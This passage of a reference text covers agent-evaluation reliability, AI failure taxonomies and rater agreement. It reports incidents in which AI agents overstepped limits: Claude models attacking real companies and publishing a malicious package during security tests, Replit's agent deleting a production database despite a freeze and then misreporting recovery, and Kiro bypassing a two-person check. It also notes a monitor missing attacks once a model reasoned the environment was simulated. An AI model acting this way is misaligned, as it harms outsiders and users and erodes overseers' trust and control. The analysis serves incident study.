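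The theory splits the variance of the scores among the facets and their interactions. Which variance counts as signal depends on what the tester wants to compare. Someone choosing a model wants differences that persist across tasks and harnesses, so an advantage that a model has in only one harness is noise. If a clinic is buying a complete agent that includes that harness, the same advantage is signal.

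Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to public agent leaderboards. Their main dataset has 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 harnesses, counting each model's reasoning settings separately. On a single benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(th))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. MT is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, MH is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others, and E is the remaining variance. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. Reliability ranges from 0, when the ranking is all noise, to 1, when it has no noise. The formula omits any harness effect that helps every model equally, because it doesn't change their order.

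If M = 1, MT = 2, MH = 1 and E = 3, reliability with 50 tasks and one harness is 1/(1 + 0.04 + 1 + 0.06) = 0.48. Increasing the number of tasks to 500 raises it only to 0.50, because the MH term is still 1. Using 50 tasks and two harnesses raises it to 0.64, with a fifth as many runs as the 500-task design.

The leaderboards show the same pattern. Rankings of complete agents, including the harness, were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994, while the reliability of rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of any of the nine model rankings by at most about 0.10.

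They also calculate reliability across harnesses, which measures how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks. It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Changing the harness could largely reorder the models on Online-Mind2Web but would preserve most of the ranking on CORE-Bench Hard.

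These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the benchmarks is probably real, but the exact figures could change considerably with more harnesses. The same problem affects safety scores, where Gringras estimated a reliability of 0.251 with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

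Using more kinds of task helps when comparing models over a wide range of work. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of the models against four benchmarks they had left out. Their rankings agreed with those benchmarks better than simple average scores did, although three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

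Low reliability doesn't explain why a particular run failed. It can also result from comparing models that are about equally good, which makes M small. But the variances can suggest which factor to test first. In the data, there was an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the harness than with the model, even though neither clearly mattered more for overall scores. If the clinic's agent books appointments well but keeps failing to update records, trying another harness may be a better first test than trying another model.

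## Existing taxonomies and a classification by factor

Once the clinic has traced a failure, it will want to classify it, so that it can count similar failures and pass each one to someone who can fix it. Several published taxonomies could be used for this, some based on cause and others on harm, and their groupings can be very different.

Suppose the faulty label search and the cheaper model each give an asthma patient an appointment two weeks away, and both patients get worse while they wait. A taxonomy that sorts failures by harm puts the two cases together because the harm is the same, but one that sorts by cause should separate them, because a programmer needs to fix the label search, while the other case needs a better model.

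### Schemes of causes and schemes of harms

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near harm involving AI, hosts several taxonomies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) divides them into those that classify causes and those that classify harms.

Two of them classify causes:

- Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) records what a system was for, such as recognising faces, which technology it used, and which technical fault made it misbehave. Coders mark each label as "known" or "potential".
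- The MIT causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

Two classify harms:

- The framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen.
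- The MIT domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues see some value in having several, because classifying incidents by cause and by harm helps answer different questions. They worry more about conflicting definitions of an "incident", since legal duties depend on them. If a receptionist notices the asthma patient's late appointment and moves it earlier, the clinic has had a failure but no one has been harmed. The AI Incident Database's definition of near harm covers this case, but the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" excludes near misses.

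*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists the ways in which AI products don't work. It sorts 283 cases, selected from a repository of more than 800, into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, post-deployment failures and communication failures. Predicting criminality from a photograph is an impossible task because there is no plausible link between a person's face and their crimes. Communication failures occur when a seller overstates or misrepresents what a product can do. The scheme covers only part of the deployment context because it focuses on faults in the product and leaves out failures in the surrounding infrastructure or environment.

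Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's error to the organisation's practices. In their scheme, the immediate cause of an incident is a cognitive error, in which an agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a bad decision or carries out an action wrongly. System factors and contextual factors contribute to that error. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, and include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent uses.

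One incident can therefore belong under several headings. If hidden text on a web page causes an agent to send private data to a stranger, the text is a contextual factor and the lack of a filter to catch it is a system factor.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures by system layer so that each can go to the team that owns the layer. The six classes are model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. The title refers to failures that no measurement in use can distinguish from normal operation. The clinic would have this problem if it audited only its model's replies, because the faulty label search leaves them unchanged.

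Bajaj judged 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) to be silent, meaning that no alert went off and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The cases are few and mostly serious, so this figure doesn't estimate how often AI failures are silent in general. All six examples of operational failure are composites that Bajaj constructed. Bajaj is also inconsistent about which class of failure is always silent, naming operational failures in the abstract and evaluation failures in the main text.

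The table shows where the main headings of each scheme leave room for inputs, deployment context and readers.

| Scheme | Classifies | Inputs | Deployment context | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Causes | Post-deployment failures | Engineering failures, in part | Communication failures, if a seller misled them |
| GMF | Causes | Technical fault | Technology used, or technical fault | No main heading |
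| MIT causal taxonomy | Causes | No main heading | Only whether deployment had begun | "Human", if they caused the event |
| CSET | Harms | No main heading | No main heading | Only as people harmed |
| Ezell and colleagues | Causes | Contextual factors | System prompt and scaffolding under system factors, tools under contextual factors | No main heading |
| Bajaj | Causes, by layer | Model drift, in part | Infrastructure and integration | Safety and compliance, in part |

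Similar words can mean different things in these schemes. Ezell and colleagues class a system prompt as a system factor and a user's message as a contextual one, whereas the four-factor division puts the system prompt under deployment context and the message under input. Bajaj's "model drift" covers a provider's unannounced update, a change in the mix of inputs, and prompts so long that quality drops. The clinic would respond to the first by requesting a fixed version, to the second by collecting new examples, and to the third by shortening its prompts.

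Existing taxonomies cover readers the least. If a patient acts on the wrong half of a correct reply, the clearest category for the cause in the MIT causal taxonomy is "human", but that category would also cover the programmer who wrote the faulty label search.

### 695 incidents at two levels of autonomy

People often have a chance to notice or stop a fault before it does harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classify what went wrong at that stage. They started with 3,754 records from two public repositories and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent failed someone who was using or encountering it. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants.

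The researchers coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while people only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. After more than 16 rounds of revision, the researchers settled on 12 failure modes, all of which appeared at both levels of autonomy. An incident can have more than one mode.

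| Failure mode | Low | High | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | 63 | 25 | Chatbots claimed to be licensed therapists | Reddit users took a bot's posts for a person's |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | ChatGPT invented newspaper articles | A coding assistant allegedly copied code without mentioning its licence |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | Alexa sent a private conversation to a husband's employee | An agent tidying a desktop removed a folder of family photographs |
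| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | A man could not stop Alexa's loud music from his phone | Replit's agent deleted a database despite a freeze |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | An image tool lightened a student's skin when she asked for a professional photo | An agent asked to find cheap eggs bought some |
| Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | A consultancy's report contained invented references | An agent's reversed access check ended up in more than 170 apps |
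| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | A news alert announced a darts champion before the final | An agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Failed intervention or handoff | 25 | 17 | A companion chatbot continued its sexual advances after users objected | An agent kept deleting emails after repeated commands to stop |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | A false accusation returned three days after its removal | An agent erased a drive, bypassing the recycle bin |
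| Behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | ChatGPT used names that users had never given it | Customers gradually talked a vending agent into giving away stock |
| Overextended authority | 16 | 28 | Copilot still returned code that its owners had made private | An agent used an engineer's access to bypass a two-person check |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | A teenager became intensely attached to a companion chatbot | A driver largely stopped supervising his car's Autopilot |

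A more autonomous agent does more before a person is next involved, and this changes the form its failures take. What needs repair is usually a statement at low autonomy and an action at high autonomy. Someone can at least try to correct a statement, but an action may have destroyed whatever was needed to reverse it.

The harm can also affect people who never used the agent. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back.

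Wang and colleagues conclude that how people deploy an agent determines what they can see, stop and undo. The egg incident is a persuasive example, because an agent that could only report prices would have returned a list. But the incidents don't include a controlled comparison of the same model on the same task with different permissions. The researchers recommend such tests.

Finding all 12 modes at both levels of autonomy is less surprising given that the researchers derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents and revised them until they fitted. They acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. When they checked 280 records that their search had not selected, they found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the differences in form may come from newer products.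 The counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they don't measure how often each failure happens.

Naming a failure mode doesn't identify its cause either. "Undetected failure" accurately describes the reversed access check but doesn't explain why the agent wrote it backwards.

### Naming a failure by the smallest change

This reference bases the following classification on the experiments in the earlier sections. It names each failure by the fewest factors that would have had to change to remove it. A tester restores the inputs, the deployment context or the reader, first separately and then together, until the outcome meets the standard. If restoring all three is not enough, the failure counts as a model failure.

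| Kind of failure | Example from the clinic | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The model handles a Hindi message badly in Roman letters but well in native script | Convert such messages, or train the model on more of them |
| Context | The label search misreads a good reply | Repair the harness, change the endpoint or restrict permissions |
| Reader | A patient acts on the wrong half of a good reply | Put one clear instruction first, or have a nurse follow up |
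| Combination | The brother's remark misleads the model, and the label search is also faulty | Correct both |
| Model | The cheaper model gets the original message wrong | Retrain or replace the model, or stop using it for this task |

In the combination, neither repair works alone, so the clinic has to keep the first one in place while it tests the second.

An interaction can also have the opposite result, where restoring either factor alone removes the failure. Failures from the nursing home's cut-off messages are of this kind. They count as both input and context failures, and the clinic can choose the easier remedy.

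The classification also needs limits on which changes count. If a doctor rewrote every reply, nearly every failure would disappear, and all of those would be classed as context failures. Easier questions would remove most of the rest. Defining "shift" so broadly that it explains every failure creates the same problem. A change to the context should therefore restore conditions in which the system worked or which its specification required. For a single failure, the replacement message should make the same request and have the same right answer. For a rise in the failure rate, the natural comparison is the earlier mix of messages.

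"Model" is the least certain of these names because it covers whatever the other tests leave unexplained. Trying another model is a useful check. When the clinic had both the faulty label search and the cheaper model, the rule would classify the result as a model failure, even though fixing it required correcting both.

If every model fails, the task may be what Raji and colleagues would call impossible, and in that case the remedy is to withdraw the product. The standard may also be wrong, as it may have been for some of the contested triage answers, in which case the system doesn't need to change.

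### Security tests that reached real companies

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The 2026 incidents are a good test of the classification because Anthropic later reran parts of them with one thing changed.

Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but put no limits on where it could search. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

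- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information, so it looked further and attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional one's. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
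- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after recognising that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, it revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident. The assessment found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

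For the September assessment, researchers edited the transcripts at various points and had the models continue from there many times.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated one |
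| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before its next turn | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |
| Research model | None, from the point where it had originally stopped | Stopped in 5.5% of runs |
| Research model | A statement in its reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped in every run |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged with the real company in about 69% of runs |
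| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | About 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

The three models responded to different information. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission, so its behavior depended on evidence about permission rather than evidence that the company was real. The research model usually stopped only when its reasoning included an explicit statement that the target was real. It also initially had no way to give up. When new instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

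Whether the break-ins were context failures depends on the standard. If the standard is that no outsider is harmed, cutting the machines off from the internet would have been enough to meet it, as Anthropic believes. The break-ins would then not have happened without the misconfiguration, and the smallest change that would have prevented them is to the deployment context, so by this standard they were context failures.

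A stricter standard is that a model should not attack a system when it has good evidence that the system is real. Disconnecting the machines would have prevented the harm without making the model meet this standard. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described only about 1% that way in its reasoning. It could recognise the evidence but discounted it, so this part of the failure was not a lack of ability.

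Changing the model gave mixed results. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it went ahead in about 77% of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 never did. But at a decisive point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 went ahead nearly every time. More training exercises on appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible, also reduced biased reasoning. A version of Mythos 5 given these extra exercises from midway through its training scored 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

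The evidence supports classifying the harm to outsiders under "context" and at least part of Mythos 5's conduct under "model". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so this kind of behaviour doesn't depend on an accidental connection.

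The reruns are imperfect experiments because they began partway through transcripts, some of which already contained harmful actions, and a model may continue such behaviour more readily than it would start it. In the longer reruns, another Claude model also simulated the responses of outside systems. Anthropic also built new simulated exercises, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these exercises, so the rates don't predict how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

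### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent. He told it repeatedly not to change anything, but it deleted his company's live production database. The agent then wrote that restoring the earlier version would not work. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data manually.

According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and improving its recovery system. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code.

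This was a context failure if the standard is that live data stays intact. If the development and live databases had been separate, an agent working on the development copy could not have deleted the live one, whatever commands the model generated.

If the agent is judged by whether it obeyed the freeze, separating the databases isn't enough, because deleting the development copy would also have violated it. A planning-only mode might have prevented any deletion. A clearer instruction or another model might also have worked, but finding out would require reruns like Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent treats a prohibition in a prompt as one request among several, not as a limit it cannot break.

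The false statement about recovery was a separate failure. Lemkin suspected that the agent had made it up or did not know which recovery options existed. The fault would lie in the harness if it had not described those options to the agent, and probably in the model if the agent had the description and still invented an answer. Lemkin's scepticism limited the damage, since a more trusting user might have given up on the data. The incident therefore needs at least three entries: the loss of live data, the disobedience and the false statement.

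### Where the schemes disagree

The next table applies the schemes to the same two cases. Wang and colleagues assigned their scheme's label for Replit themselves. All other labels are inferred from the schemes' headings, and another coder could reasonably choose differently.

| Scheme | Anthropic's security tests | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human for the misconfiguration, AI for the break-ins; before release | AI, or human for the permissions; after deployment |
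| CSET | Harm to the companies and their data | Loss of data, at least temporarily |
| Raji and colleagues | Missing safety feature, or outside the scheme as an infrastructure fault | Missing safety feature |
| Ezell and colleagues | Training, open network and misread evidence | Excessive access and a bad decision |
| Bajaj | Operational, because nobody noticed the open connection | Integration |
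| Wang and colleagues | Boundary violation, if a test counts as deployment | Insufficient control |
| By factor | Context for the harm, model for part of the conduct | Context for the lost data, undecided for the disobedience |

Some disagreements between taxonomies arise because they classify different aspects of the same failure, so both labels can be right. In the Replit case, "insufficient control" refers to what Lemkin could do, and "context" refers to what would have protected his data.

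Schemes can also disagree because one separates cases that another combines. The agent that deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds was part of a different company's project. Wang and colleagues use it to illustrate "no timely intervention", not "insufficient control". If the criterion is access to live data, both deletions are context failures, because each agent had access that its task did not require. The distinction between the two categories matters more to someone designing a stop button than to someone setting permissions.

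Disagreements about the facts affect some schemes more than others. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, describes the data loss as permanent, but Fortune reported a recovery. If the loss had been permanent, a scheme of harms would record more serious damage, and "no effective repair" would also apply. A classification by factor would still name the failure after the same factor, because separate databases would have prevented the deletion either way.

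Classifying an incident by factor depends more on how well it was investigated. Anthropic changed its view of the same three incidents within about six weeks, partly because the reruns provided information that the original transcripts could not. Public repositories rarely contain enough detail for this kind of classification. According to Wang and colleagues, the two they used do not record how autonomous an agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could have undone the result. For many public incidents, the factor should therefore be recorded as "unknown".

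The security tests also illustrate Bajaj's point about failures that monitoring misses. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A classification by factor could treat the monitor's poor detection of the attack as a second failure and attribute it to part of the monitor's input.

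### When several names fit

Two objections to classifying failures by factor are correct. A failure may have no single correct name, because reversing any one of several changes may be enough to fix it, and the name depends on the highest failure rate considered acceptable. In the nursing-home experiment, the failure rate was 40% with new inputs, a new harness and new readers. Restoring the inputs alone reduced it to 14%, the harness alone to 22% and the readers alone to 20%. Restoring any one of the three is enough if the clinic accepts a failure rate of 22%, but only restoring the inputs is enough if it accepts at most 15%.

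| Highest acceptable rate | Smallest sufficient change | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Inputs, harness or readers | Input, context or reader |
| 15% | Inputs | Input |
| 10% | Readers, together with either inputs or harness | Combination |
| 5% | All three | Combination |
| 3% | None, since the rate was 4% originally | Model |

The experiment produced only one set of results, but every kind of failure appears in the table, so naming a failure means little without stating the standard. The clinic should record the standard, every smallest change that meets it, and whether anyone has tested those changes or only assumed they would work. Shapley shares would always give one figure per factor, but not show which changes are enough to meet the standard.

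Recording more than one cause of a failure is often useful, because a record that named only one would make the remedies for the others look unnecessary. Disconnecting a test network protects outsiders from every model that runs on it, but doesn't help when a customer deliberately gives a model internet access. Better training could help in both situations, but less reliably. Anthropic is pursuing both remedies.

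### Cause is not responsibility

The name of a failure identifies a change that would have prevented it, but not who should have made it. In one of Bajaj's examples, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Someone could trace the error to the model or to the lack of a check against the real policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

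A context failure does not excuse the developer either. Anthropic and Irregular shared the misunderstanding about internet access, but Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. In other cases, the customer controls the context. Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed a two-person check because it had inherited an engineer's access, and Wang and colleagues argue that whoever configures an agent is partly responsible for the consequences.

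"Reader" is the easiest name to misuse because it can sound like blame. Bajaj discusses a New York lawyer who filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the cases would have prevented the failure, and courts expect lawyers to do this as a professional duty. The clinic's patient also misread his situation, but he had no medical training, and the reply put its least urgent-sounding instruction last. Both are reader failures, but the clinic had a duty to write advice its patients could follow, and it could have anticipated that some would remember only the final sentence.

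## Whether raters agree on the kind of failure

When the clinic can't rerun a failure, someone has to read the record and choose a label. If the clinic counts the labels to decide what to repair, two people reading the same records need to choose the same labels, or the counts will depend partly on who read the records.

The share of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading. Suppose two raters read the same 100 of the clinic's failures and each labels ten of them "reader", but only two cases get that label from both. The raters still agree on 84 cases, the two they both labeled "reader" and the 82 that neither did. Raters who picked their ten cases at random would agree on 82 cases on average.

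Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the clinic, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, so agreement is close to what chance would produce. Real labels can show the same pattern. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two AI judges agreed 80% of the time on whether "wrong reasoning" had caused a failure, but kappa was only 0.17.

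### How the order of tests chose the commonest failure

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tried to measure a failure called Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models solved mathematics word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated each solution by comparing it with a reference answer and quoting any evidence of Collapse, badly formatted output, or Reasoning Drift, in which a solution starts correctly but a later error spreads through the rest.

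Software used this evidence to give each failure one label, testing for the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when the software tested for it first. When Beesetty moved Drift to first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common in eleven of them.

The order mattered because 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. This overlap is unsurprising because a model that drops part of a problem halfway through has also made a late error in a solution that began well.

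Across the six possible orders, Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures. The lower figure is the share with evidence of Collapse only, and the higher figure is the share with any evidence of it. Both are correct, but a reader who saw only one would not know which share it was.

### Comparing the model rater with people

Native speakers of the eleven languages judged 179 of the solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with Sonnet 5 on whether the final answer was correct (kappa 0.932). For the 142 solutions they considered wrong, they also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

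| | Person: Collapse | Person: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Sonnet 5: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

The raters agreed on 72 of the 142 solutions, or 50.7%. Sonnet 5 used the Collapse label for 66.2% of them and the people for 36.6%, so the agreement expected by chance is

0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 = 0.457

Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or 0.093 before rounding.

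A value this low could mean that the category is too vague to apply consistently, or that one rater is applying it differently. To find out which, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language judge the same 142 solutions. On the 121 that received a definite answer, the two sets of people agreed at 0.659, while neither agreed with Sonnet 5 at more than 0.094. Counting all 21 "unclear" answers as Collapse lowers the human figure to 0.467, still much higher than 0.094.

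DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed moderately with Sonnet 5 (0.348) but hardly at all with the human raters, so comparing only the two models would have been misleading.

### Different instructions and a missing clause

Most of the disagreement came from differences in the instructions. Sonnet 5 had to search every solution for every kind of failure, and the definition of Collapse it was given included parts of a problem that the model had invented. The human raters answered one yes-or-no question and were given a narrower definition and an example.

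When Beesetty gave Sonnet 5 the human raters' instructions, its agreement with the second group of human raters rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 solutions where every rater gave a definite answer. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197. The experiment changed several parts of the instructions at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. The human raters also shared a definition and an example, so their agreement shows that others could reproduce their labels with the same instructions, but it doesn't show that the labels were right.

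A faulty translation caused some of the other disagreements. In the English version of one problem, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese versions left out the spots, which changed the right answer from 89% to 11%, but the reference answer stayed at 89%. No model gave the reference answer in either translation.

Sonnet 5 found Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions in the sample, whereas the two sets of human raters found it in 4 and 8. Many of the models had answered the question they were given, so the error was in the test dataset rather than in their reasoning.

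Over the whole sample, Sonnet 5 used the Collapse label 1.81 times as often as the first set of people. Without the group of problems that contained the faulty translation, the ratio fell to 1.17, but kappa rose only from 0.093 to 0.180. The translation therefore helps explain why Sonnet 5 used the label so often, but not why it disagreed with people about individual solutions.

The study covers one category of failure and eight basic problems with varied numbers, so other taxonomies may be more or less reliable.

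### Who rated the failures in other schemes

Most published agreement figures are higher than Beesetty's 0.093, but they come from different kinds of rater and sometimes from very few cases. MAST sorts failures in teams of AI agents into 14 kinds. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) and *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also classify agents' failures, while *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies reasoning errors in models with compressed weights.

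| Scheme | Raters | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj | The author and one engineer | 20 | Kappa 1.00 |
| MAST | Three people | 15 | Kappa 0.88 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | People | Not comparable | Kappa 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the question |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Three people | 536 | Kappa 0.574 for the exact set of labels |
| *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* | Two AI judges | 600 | Same label 71.3% of the time |

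Perfect agreement on 20 cases doesn't rule out some disagreement across all incidents. Two raters who would agree on 83% of all incidents have about a 2.5% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row, so Bajaj's result is just compatible with a true kappa of about 0.8. The engineer worked independently, although Bajaj cites the engineer's paper on AI failures.

The descriptions also made the task easier. Both raters put a Waymo error under "evaluation" because the description named a gap in the evaluation data as the cause. Someone starting from raw logs would have had to find that gap first. Giving Potts and Sudhof's AI judges a shared summary likewise raised their agreement with each other.

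Two people agreed closely when they classified failures using the scheme in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (kappa 0.906). Two AI judges using the same scheme agreed on 90.3% of the outputs with no failure, but on none of those labelled "confidence snowballing", in which an early error spreads unnoticed. An average agreement rate can therefore hide a category that raters apply too inconsistently for its counts to be useful.

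ErrorAtlas has no comparable figure for human agreement. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) built it in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* by having a language model describe the first major error in each of about 7,000 wrong answers, drawn from 83 models on 35 datasets, and sort the descriptions into categories. This produced 17 main categories, such as "computation error" and "missing required element".

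A second model checked the labels by choosing between each error's assigned category and another picked at random. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This is an easy test, because the random category is usually far from the right one. A judge could reject "unit conversion error" for an invented historical date and still be unable to tell "incomplete reasoning" from "logical reasoning error".

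Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reworded the prompt that produced the descriptions. In 25 of the 100 pairs they inspected, the new description named a different error. They call error categories "inherently soft" because one mistake can have several underlying problems. Recording only the first major error avoids a choice among several labels, but the label then depends on a rule, much as it did on Beesetty's order of tests.

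### Checks before counting labels

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares how often different models fail in a particular way. The clinic could apply them to its own records:

- **Overlap:** let a failure have several labels, and report how many do.
- **Order:** if each failure must have one label, repeat the count with the tests in a different order. If the most common failure changes, report how many cases have evidence for each category instead.
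- **A shared sample:** have people and any model rater label the same cases independently. At least two people should label each case, or the clinic can't tell a vague category from an unusual rater.
- **Disagreements:** find the cases that produce a consistent difference between raters and read them. The cause may be a faulty question.

A sample used to compare raters should include difficult cases. In an early sample from six languages, Sonnet 5 and the people used the Collapse label at nearly the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%). The gap between them was not yet visible because the first results to come back were for the languages in which the models did best.

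Raters can disagree on the kind of failure even when they can choose several labels. In *Repair or Resample?*, which allowed more than one category per case, all three raters chose exactly the same set in only 52% of cases. Agreement was weakest for repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.374. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, agreement was initially only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases were borderline and raters interpreted the narrower categories differently. Clearer rules can help reduce such disagreements.

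### Rerunning a failure instead of reading about it

Even if every rater chooses the same label, the label may not identify the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that someone reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that occurred alongside the failure. MAST's verification failures, for example, also appear often in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on part of its history should change that part and rerun the agent, or use a method validated against such reruns.

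Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, had four leading models read failed runs by coding agents and mark the first mistake in each. The researchers then restarted the agents from different points to estimate the chance of success at each step. For 66% of the labels, that chance did not fall at the marked step, and the models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers.

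People also find it hard to identify the decisive mistake in an agent's run. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 human labels for this mistake in *DoVer* and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of those, the agent had tried several approaches and could have gone wrong separately in each. Their method edits a suspect instruction or plan and reruns the agent from that point. It confirmed or ruled out 30 to 60% of the suspected causes, and sometimes several edits each repaired the same failure.

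The classification by factor relies on similar tests, so a rater only has to decide whether the outcome of each rerun meets the standard. Beesetty's raters agreed very well on this kind of question when they judged whether answers were correct, but their problems had numerical answers. Doctors disagreed about some of the triage advice, and the two AI judges in IatroBench hardly agreed on which replies left something out. Rerunning a case therefore removes disagreement about categories, but raters can still disagree about what counts as a failure.

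It also takes much more work. ErrorAtlas took about 7,200 model calls, or roughly one per failure. Restoring three factors separately, in pairs and all together takes seven conditions, so at 20 runs each, classifying one failure would take 140 runs. If the standard is the reader's decision, the clinic would also need 140 people who had not seen the reply before. The clinic could stop early if restoring one factor clearly solved the problem, but it would then miss any other factor that was enough on its own.

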